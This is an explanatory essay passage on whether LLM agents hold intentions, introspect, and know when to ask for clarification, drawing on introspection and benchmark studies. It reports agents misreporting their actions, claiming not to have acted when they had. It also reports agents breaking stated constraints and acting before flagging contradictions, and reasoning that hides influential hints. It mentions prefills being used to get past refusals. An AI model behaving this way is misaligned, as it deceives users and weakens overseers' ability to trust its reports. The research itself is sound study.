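The weak step is the inference from what we owe a system to what the system is disposed to do. Suppose the agent checks the dates before answering, withdraws an explanation that turns out to be wrong, and asks about signed reports because the answer matters to the user. It has given her goal all the weight it should, yet she owes it nothing, even if she closes the window while it is replying. That may be because nothing she does can hurt it. Almotahari suggests that models can't suffer the kind of harm that would make disrespect wrong. This would explain why we owe them nothing, but it doesn't imply anything about how they treat our goals.

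Almotahari's reply is that discursive respect is partly defined by its power to create an obligation, so a disposition that creates none is something else. That may be true by definition, but the user relies on the agent's answer because the agent tries to get things right for her, and it could do that whether or not she would owe it an apology. Almotahari's more direct evidence is that models state falsehoods because their training rewards plausible text. This is a better reason for doubt, and researchers can test it.

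If Almotahari is right, the agent's explanation is more like a clock reading than a person's testimony. The user could still learn from it why her files were gone, if it is reliable. The argument applies less directly to the agent's question, because the user would be the one passing on knowledge in answering it.

Fenoglio (2026) takes a related view in *Asymmetric Communication*, and no test of behaviour could refute it. Fenoglio argues that making a commitment means having a place in a practice where others can challenge you and hold you to account, and that people currently have no such practice with language models. On this view, when the agent says it will keep the signed reports, it hasn't promised anything, and people bear all the responsibility if the reports disappear. That seems right about promises, but an intention is a different sort of commitment. Someone alone on an island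 can intend to build a raft without being accountable to anyone, and the agent's plan to keep the reports could guide its commands in the same way.

### Who would hold the intention?

The "I" in "I was freeing up space" also needs to refer to something. The network is a poor candidate because its weights stay fixed while many copies work for different users at once, and nothing in them concerns this user's disk. The weights may give the model a tendency to form plans, but a particular plan, such as ending a line with "rabbit", exists only while the model is running on a particular text.

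If the model is playing a role, the intention might instead belong to the assistant character. The character would then intend to free up space the way Hamlet intends to avenge his father. But the reports really disappear, and something real has to explain why these files were deleted rather than others.

The whole agent, including the model, the harness and the record, is the best candidate for having an intention that lasts through a long job. If the agent writes "free 20 gigabytes, keep anything signed" at the start, that line stays in the record, and the model rereads it each time the harness calls the model. The plan can then stay stable, rule out conflicting commands and lead the agent to look for other means. A company's plans can similarly survive a change of staff because they are in the minutes, but only if people still act on them.

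An observer could test whether the written plan guides the agent by changing it. If the observer edits the line to read "keep only contracts" and the agent starts deleting signed invoices, the plan was guiding it. If the agent still keeps everything signed, it may be working from the user's original request, or the line may never have affected what it did. The observer could also switch to a different model halfway through. If the new model finishes the job in the same way, the intention belonged more to the agent than to either model.

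If the intention belongs to the whole agent, there is an awkward consequence when Claude Code condenses a long record and the summary omits the plan. The agent could then have lost its intention to keep signed reports, even though no one changed its mind and the same model still answers as "I".

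## When it states its intention, does the statement come from what is happening inside it?

Even if the file-deleting agent had a plan before the user interrupted it, its statement that it was freeing up space might not come from that plan and might be true only by luck. Introspection is a report on an internal state that depends on the state itself, not on evidence available to an outside observer. Confabulation is a sincere-sounding explanation that a speaker makes up to fit its own behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that conversation alone can't distinguish the two. Models have learned from a lot of text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can sound introspective whether or not they have any access to their internal states.

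Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this problem by altering models' internal states and checking whether their reports changed to match.

### What would count as introspection?

Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state, including accuracy and grounding. Accuracy rules out claims to knowledge the model lacks. Grounding means that a different state would have led to a different description. When a model describes itself as a transformer-based language model, the description is accurate, but the model produces it because developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

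The state must also influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. If someone steers a model to obsess about a topic, the model may recognise the obsession after a few sentences, but only by reading what it wrote, as anyone else could.

Finally, the model has to represent the fact that it is in a state before it reports that state. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is inclined to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about" and the next word is "love". The answer is accurate, depends on the internal state and doesn't come from earlier output, but the model represented nothing about its own state before it produced the word. It is better to ask whether the model notices any unexpected thoughts, because an inclination to say "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey accepts that even this gives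 only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state.

The agent's claim that it took "old" to mean unchanged for a year may well fail on internality, since the model could get this from reading its delete command in the record. Introspection matters more when the agent explains why it deleted things, because the record may not show the reason.

### Putting a concept into a model

The method, called concept injection, begins by finding the pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept. To get the pattern for "dust", Lindsey asked the model "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "dust". The remainder is a list of numbers specific to dust.

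In a new conversation, he told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on some trials. He asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. While the model read the question and answered, he multiplied the dust pattern by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at one layer of the network. The prompt was the same with or without the injection, so a consistent difference in the replies had to come from the change to the activations.

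A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought, named the right concept and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. This last requirement stops the model from working out the answer by reading its own reply. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, with the injection about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

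Lindsey tested whether the injection just made the model more likely to say yes, and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no. A model inclined to talk about dust might also claim to detect a thought so that it could bring dust up. The success rate was still 18% when the prompt removed this motive by also letting the model discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing.

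In one trial with the pattern for "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The injected concept was clearly affecting what it wrote, but its report about itself was wrong. When it succeeded, it often added details nobody could verify, such as that the thought felt overly intense. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspective awareness. A user who interrupts an agent likewise doesn't first explain which internal state she wants it to look for.

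### Did it mean to say that?

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on stated intentions. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Before the model could answer, he inserted a random word, such as "bread", into the record as if the model had said it, which researchers call a prefill. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say the word or had said it by accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

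A model could reach this answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence, work out afresh what it would have said and find that "bread" doesn't fit, as anyone with a copy of the conversation could. Or it could use what it had been about to say, because a model processing text can draw on internal results from earlier steps, including its prediction of the next word.

To see whether models used these earlier states, Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled reply. The text of the conversation was unchanged, but the model now claimed the word as intentional more often. He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and injected the pattern for a different random word as a control. The effect depended on the injected concept matching the prefilled word, so it wasn't just a result of disturbing the network. Injecting "bread"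 afterwards, while the model processed the question about whether it had meant to say it, had no similar effect, which shows that the model's answer depended on its state before the word appeared.

When the model claimed the word as its own, it also explained why the word had come to mind. It confabulated these explanations, since the word had come from the experimenter. In one example, the model began a strange explanation and then backed away from it. In another, its explanation was plausible enough for it to state confidently.

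In the experiment, changing an earlier internal state changed whether the model said "I meant to," even though the text stayed the same. This is good evidence that a model doesn't always make up its statements of intention afterwards from the text alone. ELIZA, the 1960s therapist program, had no such state for its answers to depend on.

But the experiment shows that a grounded answer can also be false. The model hadn't chosen "bread", but it claimed the word because somebody had planted a matching state. Its explanation was even less trustworthy. If the agent works the same way, "I meant to delete those" could depend on what was happening inside it at the time, while "to free up space" could be an invention. The user asked why, so she wanted the explanation, which is the less trustworthy part.

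Alternatively, the injection might have changed how the model interpreted the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural response even when the model worked out its answer afresh. Lindsey checked that models could still copy out the sentence during such injections, but accurate copying doesn't prove that their interpretation was unaffected. He allows for a range of possibilities between rereading the text and consulting a stored intention. The "intention" is also only a prediction of one word, which is less than the planned rhymes that shaped a whole line, and much less than a commitment to free up space.

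*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a fairly simple mechanism, a circuit that compares what the assistant said with what the model had predicted it would say. This would be useful to a model because people use prefills to get models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. It would also limit what an agent could report. The states from which the agent chose the first files depend on the text the model had then. If the harness later replaces that text with a summary, the model no longer has those states for comparison and has to explain the choice from the summary.

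### A thought, or just something odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that none of this establishes introspection in a strong sense. They require a report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't account for, which they call privileged access. They also require the model to represent something about its own states, such as that one of them is abnormal. Injection experiments provide privileged access by design, but a very simple mechanism could pass them. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some overall size. It would detect many injections without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

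They tested this with a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". In the prompt, they told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both also frequently reported an injected thought in gaslight trials. When Singh and colleagues added an answer option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models seemed to be detecting that something was odd, rather than detecting changes to their activations specifically.

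This is a good reason not to say the models detect injections as such. It is a weaker objection to introspection, because a system could be aware of a state without knowing where it came from, just as people can notice a tune in their heads without knowing where they heard it. Singh and colleagues accept this point and conclude only that the evidence is insufficient. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders have no access to those models' activations.

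The objection is weaker against the "bread" experiment. A general sense that something was odd should have made the model more likely to disown the word, but a matching injection made it more likely to claim it. Even so, a circuit that compares a word with an earlier prediction needn't represent that prediction as its own intention.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiments on large open-weight models and found that the models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify it. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", and their wrong guesses came earlier in the reply than their right ones. An agent could similarly detect that something had influenced which files it chose to delete, then give the most familiar reason for deleting files.

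Some small models may not even detect the injection. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injection pushes Llama-3.1-8B towards answering "yes" both to questions about its thoughts and to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey found no such bias in Opus 4.1.

### Could an outsider have told as much?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Their example uses temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. A model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges from the sentence whether its temperature is high or low. If it judges correctly, the report counts as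 introspective, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this would make introspection too easy. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. The man can correctly say that he has a fever, but anyone else who read the thermometer could also tell that he has one. The paper proposes that a system introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could by any method that uses the same amount of computation or less.

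Two experiments tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could judge their own temperature setting. In the first, the models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2, then judged whether the temperature was high or low. They nearly always said "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. In the second, each model judged the temperature used for its own sentences and for those of other models. The models had no advantage when judging their own temperature, and their accuracy was no better than guessing.

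This is a good objection to the example, but temperature is a poor test of whether models can introspect at all. The network computes the probabilities, and a procedure outside it applies the temperature when picking a token. The models may therefore have had no internal state to report. Injected concepts avoid this problem, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* agrees with Song and colleagues on the definition.

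Other comparisons with outsiders have given mixed results. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which looks like privileged access. But Siyuan Song and colleagues found that a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. They suggest that models predict similar models best, and that each model is simply most similar to itself.

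The user could try a rough version of this test by giving a different model the record of the job, up to the interruption, and asking why the agent was deleting those files. If the second model also says that the agent was freeing up space, she has no reason to think that the first answer came from anything more than the record. That explanation might still be right, but she would have learned that the agent's answer was an interpretation of the record that she could check against it.

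### What lies between the state and the report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model, detects injected concepts. By default, internal features that the paper calls gates favour the answer "no". An injection activates other features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and allow a "yes". Largely separate mechanisms in later layers identify the concept. This process is more elaborate than a link between certain concepts and the word "yes", although it may still be a specialised way of spotting anomalies.

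The ability to detect injections comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. The developers of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, published versions from each stage of training. It could first tell trials with an injection from trials without one after the stage that used pairs of better and worse responses. So this training changed more than how the model talks about itself.

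But post-training can also hide what a model is able to report. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. If an agent says it has no access to its reasons, the denial may reflect how developers taught it to answer such questions.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model could detect a concept injection after it had ended. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an opening exchange, stopped, and then asked the model about it. The exchange was fixed in advance, so its wording contained no clues, and the model could only use what it had stored while processing it. When they simply asked, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. After the model had read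 a document explaining how such introspection might work, the figures were 39.9% and 0.8%. The signal was much stronger in the later layers but faded just before the output, so the model had information about its earlier state that its answers mostly didn't reveal.

The result depended heavily on the prompt. Telling Qwen, falsely, that researchers had changed its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when it was given the document that had helped Qwen. An agent might therefore give answers of different quality to "Why are you deleting those?" and "What led you to pick those files?", even when its internal state is the same.

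Training models to give correct reports may not fix this. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that straightforward training of this kind leads to "causal bypass", in which a model relies on signals that accompany the internal state but don't depend on it. For example, an agent might learn that jobs involving old files are usually about disk space. It would often be right, but it would still say "disk space" when it was deleting files for another reason. Reports were more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data, when the researchers trained models on internal values they had deliberately changed.

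### Would the agent notice words it never wrote?

An agent works from a record that other people and programs can edit, so it may have to explain a plan it didn't make. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such edits. They used questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games, and kept only those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked it whether someone else had written any of its words.

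Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these prefills, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. As in the injection experiments, a model's failure to report something doesn't show that it lacks the information.

In 25% of the trials where the insertion was in its reasoning, Opus moved back towards its usual preference but said, when asked, that all the words were its own. In 32–40% of trials, it either flagged the insertion but went along with it, or resisted it without flagging it. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether models recognised the text as foreign, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they returned to their own preference. An agent could therefore abandon an inserted plan to delete signed reports and still tell the user that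 the plan had been its own.

It isn't clear how much introspection this involves. Some models were more likely to claim coding work as theirs when it had succeeded. In another test, Opus mentioned hidden formatting tags as a sign that it hadn't written the text. An outsider could use both cues, so detection based on them doesn't meet Song and colleagues' standard. Wang and colleagues also didn't examine the models' internal activity. When they replaced a turn in a conversation and just asked models to continue, the models almost never remarked on the change. An agent in the middle of a job is usually just continuing from earlier text too. If a faulty program added "I will remove everything from before 2024" to its record, the agent might carry on and later explain the plan as its own.

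### Reasoning on the page

When an agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, people can read that reasoning without having to ask for it. But it is also a kind of self-report, and it can omit or misdescribe the process that produced the answer.

Arithmetic provides a clear example of a model misdescribing its own process. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which reported the planned rhymes, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the total, and another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Schools teach this method and people explain addition this way in text, and the model had learned to give that explanation separately from learning how to add.

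Omissions are easier to study on a large scale, because researchers can plant something that changes a model's answer and check whether its reasoning mentions it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always listed first. The models followed this pattern on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons for the first answer. Turpin's team read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

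That was in 2023, before developers trained models specifically to reason at length. In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with that training. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that admitted it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. These models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. But in October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still cited the finding that models acknowledge such hints in only a minority of cases.

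The figures don't imply that written reasoning usually has no effect on what a model does. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that when a hint was so complicated that the model needed written steps to use it, the reasoning nearly always revealed that it had. As a rough guide, if the agent had to compare hundreds of dates and work out exceptions, its written steps probably helped it reach the result. If it just favoured the files at the top of the list, the reasoning might never mention that.

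Some researchers have begun to map which internal states a model can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compare these states to the small part of human mental activity that people can describe and use in deliberate reasoning, while most of it happens without their knowledge. They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how activations affect later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe a reportable part of the network's activity in a band of intermediate layers.

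If this is right, it could explain why some self-reports are grounded and others aren't. This is a guess, but the features that added 36 and 59 may lie outside the part the model can report, so that it could only describe the schoolbook method. The tool might also show whether "free up space" was ready for the agent to express before the user interrupted. But the concept could have been ready without influencing the choice of files. To show that the agent's statement came from its intention, researchers would have to change the representation of "free up space" and find that both the deletions and the later explanation changed.

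### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments of this kind on people. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied it.

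Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations with those of outsiders. They found that people who had only heard about a situation often gave the same reasons as people who had been in it, and were no less accurate. They concluded that people often explain what influenced them using common beliefs about what influences people, even though it feels like looking inward. If a person's account of her reasons is no better than a stranger's guess, it fails the test that Song and colleagues set for models.

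The choice-blindness experiments are an even closer parallel to inserting words that a model didn't write into its response. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when the researchers counted every later sign of suspicion. Many people justified a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In a later supermarket experiment with jam and tea, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

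The tasks are too different to say whether people or Opus 4.5 did better, although these figures look similar to the model's 9–35%. Two faces can be much alike, for instance, whereas indie games and blockbusters were opposite answers to the model's question. The more important similarity is that a person who accepts the wrong photograph gives a reason that suits it, much as the model gave reasons for having said "bread".

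Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately when they think aloud during a task than when someone asks them afterwards to explain themselves. A record made during the task doesn't depend on their later theories about their own behaviour. This is another reason to prefer the plan an agent wrote before its first command to the answer it gives after the interruption, despite the omissions in the hint experiments.

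The shoppers in these experiments knew what stockings were for, and the people with the photographs could see the faces. They understood most of the situation but were wrong about one cause of their choice. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku got the sum right but explained incorrectly how it had done so. So if the agent gives a false reason for its deletions, this doesn't prove that it failed to understand the folder.

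The comparison doesn't show that the agent understands, either. We excuse the shoppers because we have plenty of other evidence that people understand shopping, but the user may have no such evidence that her agent understands her files. Its false explanation is still a problem, because she might give it a bigger disk to stop the deletions. But an agent that was wrong about why it picked those reports might still know that they were the only copies and that she would want them back.

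## Does it ask when it needs to know?

An agent that gives a false reason for its deletions may still understand the folder, so a user needs evidence other than its explanations. Its question about signed reports may provide it. To ask a useful question, the agent has to be right about what the user might want, what information it already has and what could go wrong, but it doesn't have to be right about its own workings. One question proves little, though, because an agent that asks before every deletion will sometimes ask at the right moment. The user would learn more if she also knew when the agent doesn't ask.

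### What is an answer worth?

Decision theory measures a question by the value of information, which is how much better one can expect to do after learning an answer than by acting without it. Asking also takes the user's time, so

value of asking = expected result with the answer − best expected result without it − cost of asking

and the agent should ask when this is above zero.

Suppose that deleting the right reports is worth 10, doing nothing is worth 0 and interrupting the user subtracts 1. Deleting the wrong reports is worth −40 because there are no other copies. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to "old" meaning unchanged for a year and 0.3 to it meaning replaced by a newer version. Acting on the more likely reading has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, which is worse than doing nothing. Asking first has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9. Doing nothing is the agent's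 best option without asking, so the value of asking is 9 − 0 = 9.

Now suppose that this user has nearly always meant "unchanged for a year", so the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, and that deleted files go to a bin, so a mistake has a value of only −2. Acting is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 2 = 9.76, while asking is still worth 9. The value of asking is therefore 9 − 9.76 = −0.76, so the agent should act without asking. An agent that asks out of habit would ask in both cases, while one that grasps the situation would ask only when the reports have no other copies and the meaning is in real doubt.

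With these payoffs, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong reading is above 1/(10 + L), where L is the loss from a mistake. The threshold is 2% for destroying the only copies (L = 40) and about 8% for moving files to a bin (L = 2), so an agent with a 5% chance of being wrong should ask before the first but not the second. An agent that only recognises ambiguous wording would treat the two jobs alike, because the wording is the same.

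Nobody can assign such numbers to a real folder, but people can usually agree that one situation calls for a question more than another. The formula also covers questions that the agent could answer for itself. If the agent has already listed the folder and seen that nothing is signed, its question about signed reports fails Searle's conditions for a sincere question and only leaves the user worse off by 1.

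### Removing something the agent needs

Researchers can create a need to ask by removing part of the instructions from a task that agents can do. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 underspecified variants of office, software and tool-use tasks by deleting details about the goal, constraints, inputs or context. They then ran agents on each variant to see whether the missing detail mattered, which is a better measure of the need to ask than how vague a request looks. The agents always failed on some variants, had mixed results on others, and reliably worked out what was missing on the rest.

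Five models then attempted the variants with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that knew the deleted details and discussed only those. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved each of the 100 originals in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47 of the variants without the tool and 78 with it. On the software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts and solved 91 variants with the tool, up from 69 without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet's low rate of asking was partly reasonable, since it solved 79 variants without help, but GPT-5.2's score shows that the simulated user could provide some useful answers.

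In another experiment, Pu and colleagues varied the user's availability. They told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer questions, was available if needed, or was very busy and should be disturbed only to prevent a factual failure. Sonnet asked an average of 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing detail was critical and the user was waiting. It asked 0.22 when agents could infer the detail and the user was busy, and the other combinations came in between. This pattern matches the formula. However, the prompts practically specified how much to ask, so Sonnet may have adjusted to the user's availability simply by following instructions. Its adjustment to the importance of the detail is better evidence, because it wasn't told which details were critical.

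### Asking too little

Often the need to ask a question appears only after work has begun. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put 1,131 "blockers" into 300 software and database tasks. A blocker is missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that prevents a correct result. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in a database looks clear until the agent finds that nothing defines "quick". The agents could ask a tool questions. It gave the missing information if the question addressed a blocker and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

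When Trinh and colleagues supplied all the information in advance, four models solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the models had to ask for it, they solved between 5% and 39%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, asked questions about 61% of the blockers, while GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14%. On the software tasks, no model asked about half of the blockers, and the best solved about one task in ten.

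Part of this collapse comes from how tasks were scored, since each had three to five blockers and an agent had to resolve all of them. An agent with a 60% chance of noticing each of four blockers has only a 13% chance of noticing all four in one attempt. The share of blockers it asks about is therefore a fairer measure of its judgement than the share of tasks it solves. Opus's questions depended on what it had found. When it could read a database task but not explore the database, it asked about only 11% of the blockers, whereas a stock list of sensible questions would have covered the same share whether or not it could explore.

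The same tendency appears in ordinary conversation. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), which covers 6,120 multi-turn exchanges with six kinds of simulated user, reports that ten models consistently asked for too little clarification.

Agents seem especially unlikely to ask what they are allowed to do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 48 tasks, each in seven versions, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. Each combination of five models and four harnesses ran every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents completed 13.8% of the tasks when the goal was missing, compared with 77.0% when they had full information. They completed 77.5% when the constraints were missing, but every completed run broke a rule that the full version stated.

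Even when the instructions mentioned a rule but left its scope unclear, the agents complied in only 46.6% of runs. An agent can keep working when a prohibition is unclear, but not when its goal is missing. If agents ask mainly when they are stuck, their questions depend more on what blocks their work than on what the user could lose. In the old reports example, such an agent would ask where the folder was but not whether any of the files were off limits.

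Huang and colleagues never answered the agents' questions, so they estimated how much answers would have helped. When an agent asked a question during a run, they replaced the result of that run with the agent's average result under full information. By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only about 3 when the constraints were missing or unclear.

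They also found that the harness can matter more than the model. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% of runs in the other three. So a user who switches her agent's software to NullClaw might see it ask two or three times as often, although the model and whatever it understands haven't changed.

### Asking too much, or about the wrong thing

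An agent can also look thoughtful by asking more than it needs to. In the tool-use tasks that Pu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of attempts, although agents could infer the missing detail in 20 of the 100 variants. It asked the user about twice as many questions as Sonnet 4.5, but each model solved 32 more variants than it had without asking. A language model reviewed the attempts that contained questions and judged that 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's included unnecessary ones.

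An agent may be right to ask for clarification but still ask poor questions. The reviewer's most common complaint was about question quality, usually because the agent had combined several questions into one. In the database tasks with hidden blockers, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about nearly as many blockers as Opus 4.6 did, but only 36% of its questions addressed a blocker, compared with 54% of Opus's. Trinh and colleagues combine the share of blockers asked about and the share of questions that addressed one into a single score, which is low if either share is low. An agent that asked fifty questions to find four out of five blockers would score only 14.5%.

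Some misplaced questions come from confusing two kinds of doubt. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because many shirts fit the description, or because the user never mentioned a size. It can resolve the first doubt by searching more carefully, but only the user knows the size. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report the two doubts as separate numbers, and ordinary code triggered a question whenever doubt about the request passed a threshold. Half the tasks were underspecified. On household tasks, a combined score for asking when necessary and only when necessary was on average 73% higher than with a single confidence rating. Models can apparently tell the two doubts apart to some extent when prompted to, but the timing of the questions was partly due to the code that applied the threshold.

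### Acting in one case and holding back in the other

A test in which every task has something missing can't measure whether an agent knows when to go ahead. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by pairing tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair and refuse or ask on the other, which differs by one small change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or never acts scores zero, and one that decides at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

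The 17 models scored between 33.0% and 59.5% on the 263 pairs. They are well short of reliable, but they did better than any fixed habit could, so small changes in the situation do affect what these agents do. On average, they acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases that called for action and held back in 59.1% of those that didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 practically tied for first place, with Gemini better at going ahead (90.5% against 76.5%) and Opus better at holding back (79.0% against 65.4%).

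The results on stakes are less encouraging. When holding back was correct, the agents refused or asked in 63.0% of responses on tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62.0% on tasks that only required a report. According to the formula, the harm a mistake would do should affect whether an agent holds back. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two groups contained different tasks and a false report can also do a lot of harm. A cleaner test would give an agent the same ambiguous request twice, once with backups of the files and once without.

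In some tasks, the reason to stop emerged only after the agent had started. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the warning in a tool's output and carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of all the cases that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had not. Liu and colleagues caught most of these false claims by checking the command log as well as the reply, since the agent would have seemed cautious to anyone reading only the conversation.

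### Training a model to ask

By default, a model tends to answer without asking for clarification, and prompting doesn't reliably fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables. One ambiguous question was "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", when the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. When prompted to choose between asking and answering, the model asked less often when the question was ambiguous (about 33% of the time) than when it was clear (41%). After they trained it on example conversations, it never asked.

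They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Their method, CIGAsk, gives a question a score that depends on the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer, given the conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer, given the conversation without the reply)

The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change. Suppose this copy gives the correct amount a probability of 0.2 without the user's reply and 0.8 with it. The gain is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user only repeats the question, the probability hardly changes and the gain is close to zero. If it asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user replies "as of December 31, 2019", which resolves the ambiguity. GPT-4o played the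 user, with access to the user's intended meaning.

This kind of gain can't teach a model to start asking, because only attempts that include a question are scored for it. Li and colleagues therefore added a bonus for asking for clarification when the dataset labels a question ambiguous, and an equal penalty for not asking in those cases or for asking when the question is clear. With both rewards, the model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones. Without the bonus, it asked on only 17.1% of the ambiguous questions. With the bonus but not the gain, it asked on 76.3% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate. Learning when to ask was thus partly separate from learning what to ask.

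The trained model was far more selective than the prompted one, but a user might still find it tiresome. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. At that rate, roughly six out of ten of the model's clarifying questions would be about requests that were already clear, because clear requests are so much more common.

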